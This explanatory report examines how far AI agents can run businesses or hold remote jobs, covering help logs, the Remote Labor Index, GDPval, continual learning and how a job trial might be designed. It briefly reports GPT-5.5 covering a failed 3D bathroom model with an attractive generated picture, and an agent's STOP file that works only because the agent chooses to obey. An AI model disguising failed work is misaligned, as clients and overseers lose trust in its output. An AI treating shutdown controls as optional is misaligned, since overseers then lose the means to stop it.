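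An agent could therefore sell software for stablecoins without dealing with a bank. Suleyman's 2023 wording wouldn't allow this, because it requires a retail platform, but the 2026 wording might. The agent would still control the coins without legally owning them, and the business's owner would owe tax on the profit. To pay a factory that wants dollars, somebody would probably have to pass an identity check at an exchange.

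Some start-ups also promise banking for agents. Catena Labs, for example, announced in May 2025 that it was building a financial institution for them. Under the American rules, the bank's customer is still the person or company behind the agent, even if a product shows the agent's name.

As of late 2026, a person still has to pass the first identity check, give the agent its spending authority and sign the tax return. In Europe a person may also have to confirm individual online payments, usually on a phone, although there are exceptions for small amounts. The spending authority can be quite broad. Tally can spend the $100 on its prepaid card as it likes, and the card's limit holds whether or not Tally obeys it. Tally also has an emergency stop, a file named STOP, but it has said that when it runs in the cloud, the file works only because it chooses to obey.

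### Keeping count of the help

Some human help is unavoidable, so every agent would fail under a rule of "no human help", while a rule that allows "minor" help could excuse almost anything. Organisers need to separate three kinds of help: formal acts, such as showing a passport or signing a contract that the agent negotiated; decisions, such as choosing between two suppliers; and rescues, such as telling the agent that it has forgotten to pay a supplier.

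Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs claims that the company's agents run businesses without a human decision-maker (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). Andon Labs is the legal employer and tenant, but this is consistent with his claim, since signing a lease that somebody else chose can be a formality. Luna, one of the agents, was asked to reread its attendance policy before it dismissed a worker, which is harder to reconcile with the claim.

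A useful log would record every contact between a person and the agent, starting before the first day of trading. Each entry would include who started the contact, what information was shared, how long it took and whether it changed the outcome. Here is an invented log for the gadget shop.

| Day | Who began it | What passed between them | Minutes | Outcome changed? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
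| 2 | Agent | Person passes the bank's identity check | 20 | No | Formal |
| 5 | Agent | Person signs the factory contract without comment | 5 | No | Formal |
| 12 | Person | "Which plug does it have?" Agent corrects an order for European plugs | 1 | Yes | Rescue |
| 30 | Agent | Person picks the better of two advertisements | 4 | Yes | Decision |
| 41 | Agent | Person passes on a code the bank sent by text | 2 | No | Formal |
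| 58 | Person | Person mentions that refund requests are going unanswered | 3 | Yes | Rescue |

The person spent 35 minutes helping over two months, 27 of them on formal acts that any agent would need. A summary could accurately report the rest as eight minutes of real help, but that would understate its importance. The shortest contact, a one-minute question about the plug, mattered most. If the order was for 3,000 gadgets at $6 each, the question saved the shop from spending $18,000 on stock that American customers couldn't use. If the shop finished with a profit of $50,000, more than a third of it depended on that minute. The share might be larger, since the shop would also have had nothing to sell while it waited for new stock.

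The question contained no instruction, and the person might honestly describe it as curiosity, so the log has to record the words as well as the type of contact. It also matters who spoke first, because an agent that asks for help has at least noticed a problem. Both rescues in this log dealt with problems the agent had missed.

The fifth column is the hardest to fill in, because nobody knows what the agent would have done without the help. It might have noticed the plugs by itself the next day. Organisers could estimate this roughly by saving a copy of the agent just before each contact, then running ten copies for a few simulated days without the question about the plug. If nine never corrected the order, the question was almost certainly a rescue. This wouldn't work as well for the advertisement, because its result depends on real customers.

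Technical failures need their own rule. Restarting the organisers' computer after a crash shouldn't count against the agent, but it should count as a rescue if the agent filled the computer's memory with open web pages and didn't notice, as Saul did.

The agent shouldn't be the only one keeping the log. Tally writes its own public record, which openly reports its lack of sales, but an agent can forget a conversation or misidentify why it went well. Software could save every message, and someone with no stake in the result could classify them.

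Banking rules make it hard to keep the human role purely formal. A fair test needs a signatory who doesn't steer the business, but the bank needs an individual with "significant responsibility to control, manage, or direct" the business. Someone who had promised to sign anything might be giving the bank a false answer by claiming that responsibility. The signatory therefore needs a real power to refuse, and the log should include every refusal and every proposal the agent changed because it expected a refusal.

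## What is a drop-in remote worker?

An AI that takes a job needs much less paperwork than one that runs a company, because its employer already has a bank account, a tax number and people who can sign documents. The best-known description of such an AI is in *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, June 2024), which predicted that companies would get something "a lot like a drop-in remote worker" within a few years. The AI would join a company like a new remote hire, learn how things work there, message its colleagues on Slack and use the same software as them. Given a large project, it would independently complete work that takes a person weeks.

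OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that April. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essay. He therefore stood to gain if investors believed him, but his argument is specific enough to check.

### Three missing pieces

Aschenbrenner thought GPT-4 already had the raw intelligence to do a good part of many people's jobs, but lacked three things it needed to apply that intelligence.

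One was onboarding. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and hasn't read the company's documents or met the team. That person isn't much use yet, but will be after a month. He suggested giving the model a very long context (the text it can take into account at one time) so it could read the company's files and old messages before starting.

A drop-in remote worker would also need to handle long tasks. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a 40-hour week. GPT-4 could use only a few hundred before it got stuck or went off course, so it was like an employee who could think about a problem for a few minutes at most. He guessed that fairly little extra training in planning and catching mistakes might fix this.

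The last was using a computer as a person does, including joining video calls and working in ordinary programs. He considered this the most straightforward of the three, but progress has been slow. Patel discusses why in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. To train a model to write code, a developer can copy a software project a thousand times and have a thousand agents try the same fix. But Amazon would block a thousand agents trying the same checkout on its site. Developers can build imitation websites for practice, but so far this has taken a lot of human work.

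### The forecast for 2027

Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. He also wrote that the field was on course to have systems by then that could automate basically every job that people can do remotely. His calculations run to the end of 2027, and he warned that the error bars were large, that developers might run out of training data, and that the result might be expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

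The forecast has a little over a year left, and the three pieces have advanced unevenly. Agents have improved most at long tasks. They can keep some coding projects going for weeks, and the best ones stay coherent through a simulated year of selling snacks. Onboarding looks weaker, at least in the San Francisco boutique, where Luna wrote an attendance policy and then went months without consulting it. Agents have become much more like coworkers since 2024, as Aschenbrenner expected, but nobody has yet shown one that can take over an ordinary remote job and keep it.

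Aschenbrenner also thought the economic value of AI might jump when such a worker arrived, in what he called a "sonic boom", instead of rising steadily. A tool that reads invoices but can't pay them saves little until somebody rebuilds the payment process around it. He thought this kind of rebuilding might take so long that the drop-in worker would arrive first, and companies could then skip the redesign.

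Part of this is true by definition, since an AI that needs a redesigned workplace isn't a drop-in worker. Even Patel, who is skeptical about the date, agrees that a truly humanlike AI would spread quickly. In his December 2025 essay, he borrows a comparison with skilled immigrants, who fit into a new economy without it being rebuilt for them. An AI with the same abilities should be even easier to bring in, because it could read a company's whole message history in minutes. He concludes that companies have been slow to adopt AI mainly because it can't yet do enough.

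Comparing an AI to an immigrant works for ability but leaves out responsibility. An immigrant can sign an employment contract and answer for mistakes. Before an AI starts work, its employer has to decide which accounts it may use and who is liable if it loses the money in them.

### Why a job is more than its tasks

Suppose a company that fits kitchens employs Maria as an accounts clerk. An invoice for $18,400 arrives from a timber supplier, with a note that the supplier has changed banks. Maria's tasks are to read the invoice, match it with the order and the delivery note, enter it in the accounts and schedule the payment. An AI could do all four tasks perfectly and still send the money to a thief, because fake notices of new bank details are a common fraud.

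Maria notices because the supplier's bookkeeper always phones about such things but hasn't this time. The table shows what else goes into paying this invoice, and why a test of single tasks would miss it.

| Part of the job | What Maria does | In a test of single tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to do | Puts this invoice ahead of 30 routine ones, because payments go out on Friday | The examiner picks the invoice |
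| Remembering | Recalls that the bookkeeper always phones | The file contains every fact needed |
| Asking | Calls the supplier on the number she already had | There is nobody to call |
| Coordinating | Holds the payment and warns the colleague who orders timber | There are no colleagues |
| Being answerable | Has to explain to her manager if the money disappears | A mistake costs a mark |

Aschenbrenner's three pieces would help with the first four rows but do little for the last. A manager can fire Maria, and she has good reason to avoid that. The company could require the AI's supplier to cover losses, but somebody would still have to find out what went wrong.

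Software engineering shows how much these other parts can matter, because AI has gone further there than in most office work. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. Studies from before coding agents found that developers spent 9 to 61 percent of their time coding. In a study of 100,000 developers that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, agents increased the amount of code eightfold but releases by only 30 percent.

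They expect people to keep deciding and delivering even as models improve, because society can insist on human accountability. But they call for careful human checking partly because today's AI is unreliable. If more reliable models removed that reason, their case would depend on what laws, customers and employers require, which might not be much for Maria's routine invoices.

### Learning on the job

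Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that models can't replace employees because they don't improve with experience on the job as people do. A new employee might ask about nearly everything in her first month, but after six months she knows which suppliers bill twice and which manager never answers email.

His evidence comes from his own podcast. He spent more than a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips. He rates the results five out of ten and still pays a person to do the transcripts. When he corrects a model, it does better for the rest of the session, then loses what it learned. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next beginner.

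The cause is that a model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up notes in a separate database. Simply continuing the training doesn't solve the problem, because new lessons tend to overwrite old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning without this loss.

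Mowshowitz replies in *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning* that better notes and examples would help a lot. Patel could give the model a collection of his past corrections at the start of each session. Mowshowitz also points out that employers spend months or years training people, and that hardly anyone has put that much effort into one AI. He seems right about much of what Maria knows. She could easily write down that a supplier bills twice, but her sense that an email sounds wrong is harder to put into words.

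A larger context might remove the need for notes by holding everything that happened at work. At Aschenbrenner's rate, six months of thinking comes to about 6.2 million tokens, while the longest contexts in common use in early 2026 held one or two million. Watching a screen takes far more, since Patel puts an hour of video at about a million tokens. A long context also takes up a lot of memory. Llama 3 70B, an older model that Patel uses as an example, needs 320 kilobytes for each token, or about two terabytes for Maria's six months. Newer designs can compress this.

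Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thinks models' learning differs from human learning in degree, not in kind. People notice when something went well or badly and adjust, and developers can train a model on the same signals. Models are worse at judging their own work and need many more examples, but they are improving on both counts. He also thought that for most useful tasks, models failed for other reasons, such as being confused.

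Forecasts vary widely. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected AI to speed up AI research. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that somebody would solve the problem "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do his small company's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week.

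Research has advanced, though less than Douglas hoped. Google's Titans design adds a small memory module that changes its weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays fixed. Google's Nested Learning method, published in November 2025, gives a model some layers that learn quickly and others that change slowly to preserve old knowledge. The largest version that Transformer describes had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with an estimated trillion in a leading commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

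Some commercial products do learn from use. Cursor's code-completion model learns which suggestions programmers accept, updating from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns the same thing for everyone. Patel points out in a later essay that no such product yet learns different things for different users, which is what Maria's employer would need.

He finds self-distillation promising. After an agent has worked for a week, developers train the original model to match the predictions of the experienced copy, which has the whole week in its context. This moves the lessons into the weights without anyone having to write a scoring rule for the job. The method only helps if the agent drew the right lessons. If it decided in its first week that changed bank details are harmless, the training would make that mistake permanent.

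### Replacement may be the wrong picture

A company may never want an AI that does Maria's whole job. Her job combines data entry with phone calls because splitting them between two people would mean explaining every odd invoice twice. Ronald Coase wrote in 1937 that companies save the cost of coordinating work by keeping it together. The economist Luis Garicano and his colleagues apply this idea to single jobs, as Coy explains in *May Your Job Be Messy*. If AI changes the cost of coordination, companies may divide the work differently.

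*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) states this view most clearly. It argues that employers pay for jobs, not tasks, so the effect of AI depends on how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. If the tasks separate easily, AI takes over some of them and the job becomes narrower, but if they don't, AI helps the worker without replacing them. A summary of a talk by Garicano, published by Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, gives the example of radiologists. Geoffrey Hinton warned in 2016 that AI would displace them, but they remain among the best-paid doctors, partly because they also talk to patients, advise surgeons and decide hard cases.

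Jobs can still disappear this way, even though the AI never holds one and might fail badly at it. Suppose a larger company has three clerks who work 120 hours a week between them and spend 72 of those hours entering and matching invoices. An AI takes over that part, and checking its work takes 12 hours a week. Two people can do the remaining 60 hours of work, so when one clerk leaves, the company doesn't hire a replacement.

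*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) adds that a senior job can survive because its tasks belong together, while the less expert job that used to supply the automated task vanishes. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) is another economic model, in which companies link several AI steps in a row so that the worker only needs the skill to check the final result. It doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower, because that depends on the costs of training and handing over work.

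Counting people whom AI has replaced would miss most of these changes. New York asks companies to state in their mass layoff notices whether AI was a cause. Narayanan and Kapoor found that by late May 2026 only one company had said it was, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. They also cite an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers is growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

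The economists' argument is limited because the model by Garicano and colleagues assumes that AI handles one task and a human does the rest. An AI that could do everything Maria does, including the phone calls, would leave no tasks to protect her job. Small companies also have less room to reorganise. A company with one clerk can't save on her salary by automating 60 percent of her work unless it cuts her hours, so a complete replacement would be more useful to it. The drop-in worker is therefore a doubtful guide to how AI will spread over the next few years, but still a sensible standard for judging what an AI can do.

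### What a job tests that a shop doesn't

An employer's standard is lower than Suleyman's. Maria's manager asks her to pay the right people on time, not to multiply the company's money by ten. Most people hired as clerks can do this after some training, but very few capable adults would pass the $100,000 test. Failing at the job is therefore much better evidence than failing the test that an AI lacks something ordinary workers have.

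Luck also matters less, because a clerk makes many small decisions. Over a month of 400 invoices, an AI that gets 5 percent wrong will make about 20 mistakes, and one that gets 2 percent wrong will make about eight. If the mistakes are independent, the worse AI would match or beat the better one by chance in only about one month in a hundred. By contrast, even 20 runs of the $100,000 test can fail to show a threefold difference in the pass rate. A month of invoices is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, since a thief, for example, may not write that month.

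This test is precise, but it leaves out the hardest business decisions because the company has already made them. The company knows that it needs a clerk and what a clerk should do, while an agent with $100,000 has to work out what is worth doing. A single job also covers a narrow range of work, so an AI that does Maria's job well might be hopeless at arranging a conference.

The result is harder to interpret when colleagues fix the AI's mistakes. Suppose the AI pays in full for a delivery that arrived ten boards short. The warehouse manager notices, phones the supplier and gets the money back, as he would for any new clerk. Unless he mentions the call, the AI gets credit for accounts that are correct at the end of the month because of him.

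## How much paid remote work can AI agents complete?

A freelancer reads the instructions, does the work alone and hands over files that the client accepts or rejects. If an AI does the job instead, colleagues rarely have a chance to quietly fix its mistakes. In October 2025, Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, launched a test built on freelance projects with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Scale AI chose these projects because it thought they gave the clearest view of what agents can do on their own.

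### How the Index works

To build the *Remote Labor Index*, researchers bought 550 past projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients advertise jobs. They paid about $41 per project. The freelancers had completed an average of 89 jobs on the site. The researchers rejected more than half of the projects, added some from elsewhere and ended up with 240.

Each project consists of a brief (the instructions for the job), the files needed to do it and the work the freelancer delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a few of these projects. One is to make an animated advertisement of about a minute for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voice-over. Another is to make a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone.

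The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Some very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633, which comes to about $22 an hour. The whole set cost $143,991.

The agent gets the brief and the files, then works without help. Three people independently compare its work with the freelancer's, as a reasonable client would. The agent's work passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's did and the client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

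The judges agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two judges who each passed 3 percent of projects at random would also agree about 94 percent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the judges handle close cases, which have become more common as agents have improved. The researchers did recheck every piece of work that passed, to catch undeserved successes.

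It is also hard to know how demanding the standard is. The freelancers chose which samples to sell and probably left out their worst work, which makes the agents' task harder. But judges spent an average of 11 minutes on each comparison, and a client who has to use the files might find faults that a judge missed. Even a very good human freelancer wouldn't score 100 percent, because their work wouldn't match the original freelancer's every time.

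### From six projects to 99

At the launch, the best agent was Manus, made by Butterfly Effect. It completed six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5 percent. Those six were worth $1,720 together, so Manus completed only 1.2 percent of the work by value.

The table shows how the scores have risen since. The project counts are the rates applied to all 240 projects.

| Agent or model | Reported | Automation rate | Projects |
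|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | By June 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Mid-2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Mid-2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Scores on the Index rose very little for the first eight months or so. In mid-June 2026 a Taiwanese press report, 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026), still had Opus 4.6 in the lead. It quoted Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who heads security and policy research at Scale AI and helped create the Index, as expecting no rapid improvement. Soon afterwards Fable 5 scored nearly four times as high as Opus 4.6. Because one of the people who knew the test best was wrong so quickly, forecasts about the next year deserve some caution,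 whether they predict fast or slow progress.

Hinchcliffe (2026) reports the three November scores in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, taking them from Anthropic's comparison at the launch of Fable 5.2. Anthropic sells two of the three models, so these scores are less reliable than the earlier ones, which the Index's organisers published.

The rise is due partly to better models and partly to more generous test conditions. In the launch tests, agents could spend at most $30 on each project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. Agents also had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent to criticise their work. Manus might have done better under those conditions too. But the choice of model clearly matters a lot, because GPT-5.5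 and Opus 4.8 had nearly all of Fable 5's advantages, apart from the larger budget, and finished far behind it.

Those budgets also matter because an agent that can complete a project may still cost more than a freelancer. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 every time, the 240 attempts would have cost $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 successes. The freelancers charged $633 on average. The actual cost was lower, since most attempts stayed under the limit, but somebody would also have to check the work to separate the 38 successes from the 202 failures. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same $36,000 would produce 99 successes at about $360 each, which is less than the freelancers' average price but more than their median price.

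### What agents get wrong

The researchers sorted the failures from the launch tests and found that poor quality was the most common problem, affecting 46 percent of what the agents delivered. The work was incomplete in 36 percent of cases, had corrupt or unusable files in 18 percent, and had inconsistencies in 15 percent, with some pieces counted in more than one category. Some drawings looked like a child's. An agent might also deliver eight seconds of video when the brief asked for eight minutes, or draw a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next.

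The agents did best at sound, images and text. They separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, made sound effects for a retro video game, and produced logos, reports and interactive charts that were as good as the freelancers' versions. A program can do most of this work without using a graphical interface. GPT-5 completed more projects when it typed commands than when it used a mouse and screen, though only four compared with two.

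Sehwag called reliability the bottleneck, according to foreign news reports relayed by 商傳媒. Agents could do parts of a project but had trouble understanding the brief, finishing every part and making the parts fit together. The 商傳媒 report also claimed that poor quality wasn't the reason for the low scores, which seems to conflict with the researchers' own count. The explanation may be that "quality" can refer to either the individual pieces or the whole deliverable. An agent that produces one excellent drawing and two terrible ones has shown that it can draw, but the client still won't accept the set.

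By mid-2026 the faults had become harder to see. Fable 5's engagement ring looked convincing, but a judge who examined the prongs holding the stone found them crude. GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail. It used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead, so a client who looked only at the picture would not have noticed the problem.

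This is partly why the organisers still pay people to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched the human verdicts on older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9 percent, compared with 6.3 percent from human judges, and Opus 4.8 at 18.8 percent, compared with 8.3 percent. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which agents are bad at. The automated judge put the models in roughly the right order, so a developer could use it to see whether a new model is better than the last one, but it would overestimate how much work AI can do by a factor of two or three.

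### Twenty steps at 95 percent

A project can fail even when an agent is good at every part of it. Suppose the tree-care advertisement takes 20 steps, each depending on the one before, so that mistiming the voice-over in step three puts every later scene out of place. If the agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent.

That assumes nobody corrects anything. Now suppose the agent checks each step before moving on, and always repairs the mistakes it finds.

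| Share of mistakes the check finds | Mistakes left per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 36% |
| Half | 2.5% | 60% |
| 80% | 1% | 82% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90% |

The agent performs the steps no better in the last row than in the first. Even a mediocre check helps a lot, so it matters that the agents in the launch tests were so bad at checking their own work. They had particular trouble with buildings, games and websites, where finding a mistake means looking at the result and trying it out.

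The second agent that the Center for AI Safety added in 2026 is a check of this kind. It opens the files, takes screenshots and compares them with the brief as a demanding client would. The first agent keeps revising until the critic approves the work or the budget runs out. The center found that this improved the work, because agents tend to overrate what they produce, but it didn't publish a figure for the improvement. A critic can also share the worker's weaknesses, as the AI chief executive in Anthropic's office shop did. More rounds of criticism won't fix a robotic voice-over if neither agent can tell that it sounds robotic.

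The center found that the models' success rates were flat, or even rose slightly, as the human working time increased. By the calculation above, they should have fallen sharply. If the advertisement took a person ten hours and 20 steps, a project ten times as long might need 200 steps, and the agent would complete it without a mistake about once in 28,000 attempts.

So accumulating error can't be the main reason agents fail at these projects. Human hours are a poor guide to how many difficult steps an AI faces, since a model can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person most of a day. Many failures also seem to come from a missing skill rather than bad luck. Models can't yet reliably transcribe music, which a trained musician may do quickly, and a model without that skill will fail however short the piece is. The 36 percent figure is more useful for work such as bookkeeping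 or programming, where an agent has the skills and mostly has to avoid slips.

Multiplication may also explain the sudden jump in scores. If every project has ten parts and the client rejects it when any one of them is bad, an agent that gets each part right 70 percent of the time completes about 3 percent of projects. At 83 percent it completes 16 percent, and at 92 percent it completes 43 percent. Those results are close to the Index's record scores for October 2025, mid-2026 and November 2026, even though the agent in this example improves steadily at each part.

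Some evidence supports steady improvement of this sort. At the launch, every agent scored below 3 percent, but direct comparisons showed that newer models' work was generally closer to what a client would accept. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers of how AI had done over 6,000 job tasks. They found that AI had mostly improved gradually across many kinds of task, with little sign of sudden leaps in a few of them. They studied only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, so the finding may not hold for animation or 3D design.

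### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

A month before the Index appeared, OpenAI published a result much more favorable to AI. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task requires a deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet, and other professionals compare the model's version with an expert's without knowing which is which. Patwardhan and colleagues concluded that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality.

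GPT-5.2 scored far higher on GDPval than on the Index. When OpenAI released the model in December 2025, it announced that GPT-5.2 had matched or beaten professionals in about 71 percent of GDPval comparisons, but the model completed at most 2.5 percent of the projects in the Index.

Both results can be right. Suppose a model can write a report or build a spreadsheet as well as a professional 80 percent of the time. It scores 80 percent on a test that asks for one such file at a time. If each project instead needs four such files, all of which have to be good, and the model's chances with each file are independent, it completes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent, of the projects. If only one project in ten is of this kind and the rest need animation, 3D models or music, which the model can hardly do at all, the same model's score falls to about 4 percent.

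The kind of work probably matters most. *Remote Labor Index* describes GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration, while the Index has more design, video, audio and architecture work. An accountant who wants to know how much of her work AI can do will therefore learn more from GDPval, and a video editor more from the Index. Neither test shows what share of all remote work AI can complete, because neither uses a random sample of that work.

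OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra at its launch, so there was no official figure to compare with the model's 20.8 percent on the Index. Scores on the two tests are also hard to compare directly. A model exactly as good as the experts would win about half of its GDPval comparisons, not counting ties, so a score of 50 percent there means the model roughly equals the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues also studied how much time and money models could save under human oversight, which is a different use from handing over the whole project.

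Two earlier tests had already suggested this gap. TheAgentCompany, from late 2024, put agents in a simulated software firm with colleagues they could message, and the best agent at first completed about a quarter of its tasks. In February 2025, OpenAI's SWE-Lancer offered models freelance programming jobs from Upwork worth $1 million in total, and the best model earned about $400,000. Eight months later, newer agents earned barely 1 percent of the money available in the Index. Agents were, and still are, best at programming. They have since taken on coding projects that run for weeks, and newer tests cover other office work.

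### A research group tries to automate itself

The most demanding of these newer tests uses the work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. These tasks require a model to find the background information itself and choose its tools, whereas a freelance brief supplies most of the background.

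The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. When Epoch's Anson Ho tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed every task. The 65 percent doesn't show how many tasks the models completed, because some requirements matter more than others. If a research plan meets 13 of its 20 requirements, a colleague can fix it in half an hour when the other seven are matters of formatting, but the plan is useless if one of them is that the study should be able to answer its own question.

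*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general ability, on such tasks. None of them met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 had just scored 41 percent on the Index, so a model can now do a good deal of freelance work to a client's satisfaction and still fall short as a member of staff. Epoch is a small organisation with unusual work and probably high standards. An insurance office might be easier to satisfy, but Epoch's results don't show whether it would be.

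### Before and after the brief

In February 2026, Epoch's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed the Index, GDPval and a third test, APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham expected better scores to accompany more useful AI, but they thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for even a high score to show that AI could take over a profession.

The freelancer who animated the tree-care advertisement first had to win the job. On a site like Upwork, that means finding the job posting, writing a proposal and persuading a stranger to choose it over the others. Agents in the Index are given their jobs. When Bottleneck Labs left seven agents to find their own customers, the agents didn't get any paying ones.

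Clients also tend to be vague. The tree-care company might ask for something "friendly", and the freelancer would have to find out whether that means cartoon squirrels or smiling workmen. The Index deliberately avoids this problem by using only projects whose briefs contained enough information to do the work. When something was missing, the researchers asked the freelancer for it. The Index also excludes jobs that need a team, jobs that depend on talking to a client (such as tutoring), and jobs whose results take months to appear (such as search-engine marketing). It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. TheAgentCompany let agents question simulated colleagues who already had the answers, but real clients often don't know what they want until they see a draft.

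This omission could also make agents look worse than they are. In the Index, an agent delivers once and the judges decide. A real client who received eight seconds of video would write back to ask for the rest, and the agent might then produce it. The client would play the role of the critic in the earlier calculation, and do it better because they know what they want. How much this would raise the scores depends on whether the agent can fix a fault once someone points it out. It could probably supply a missing file, but not improve a drawing that is already the best it can do.

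Agents start each project in the Index, and each task in the other benchmarks, with an empty memory, so an agent that forgets everything between jobs can get the same score as one that doesn't. Memory would matter if the tree-care company came back a month later for a winter version of the advertisement with the same characters. The freelancer would remember that the owner hated the first shade of green and that his brother-in-law has to approve everything.

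The Index also uses a fixed set of projects, most of them from the past five years, while the market keeps changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were already asking freelancers for different services and combining skills in new ways, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours of work. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products create work as well as replace it, but the direction of the change is plausible and fits Narayanan and Kapoor's picture of humans as a moving target. An agent that completes 41 percent of the Index's projects may therefore complete a smaller share of the projects that clients still pay people to do.

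## How would one test an AI in a whole job?

Freelance projects leave out parts of a job such as finding out what is wanted and remembering last month's work. To test those, an employer would have to give an AI a real position for months and compare it with a person in the same kind of position. Nobody seems to have published such a trial as of late 2026. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found only three randomised field experiments on AI at work, all with fairly simple tasks, and described such experiments as hard to design and finance. But medical researchers have long compared new treatments with old ones, and many of their methods would work in an office.

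### Choosing the jobs

The organisers should draw vacancies at random from real remote postings, because a developer who could pick the jobs would pick ones its agent does well. They would leave out jobs that legally require a human, such as a licensed lawyer's, and publish what they left out, because the result covers only the jobs that remain.

Most employers will refuse to take part. If the organisers approach 4,000 and 100 agree, those 100 are probably keener on AI than the rest and may keep tidier records. Publishing the number of refusals at least warns readers that the sample may be unrepresentative.

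For each vacancy, a coin toss decides whether the employer hires a person or takes on the AI. The two resulting groups of jobs are called the arms of the trial. The employer has to agree before the toss to accept either outcome. Otherwise, employers who drew the AI for an important position might pull out, leaving the AI with the easier jobs. The toss also has to come before the employer advertises, so that nobody applies for a position that will go to the AI.

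### Six months at work

The agent and the human hire get the same handbook, accounts and introductions, and the same kind of manager, who can answer as many questions as they ask. But the agent's developer isn't allowed to send engineers to rebuild the company's procedures, because a drop-in worker is supposed to do the job without such changes.

The human hire may well use AI too. The organisers should allow this and record how much it happens, since a ban would make the comparison artificial. An employer in 2026 is choosing between an agent alone and a person who uses a chatbot. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) explains that careless work makes it easier to pass a trial meant to show that something new is not much worse than something old. In its extreme example, a mistake gives half of each group the new treatment and half the old one. The groups then do equally well,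 and the new treatment looks fine however bad it is. Similarly, if the human hands tasks to a model and colleagues redo the agent's work, the human's and the agent's results would look more alike.

The trial has to be long enough for people to learn the job. Suppose managers accept 80 percent of the human hires' work in the first month and 96 percent in the sixth, with an average of 89 percent, while they accept 90 percent of the agents' work throughout. The agents have the higher average, but they are six points behind in the sixth month, which is a better guide to the work the employer will get from then on. The organisers could use the acceptance rates from the last two months as the main result.

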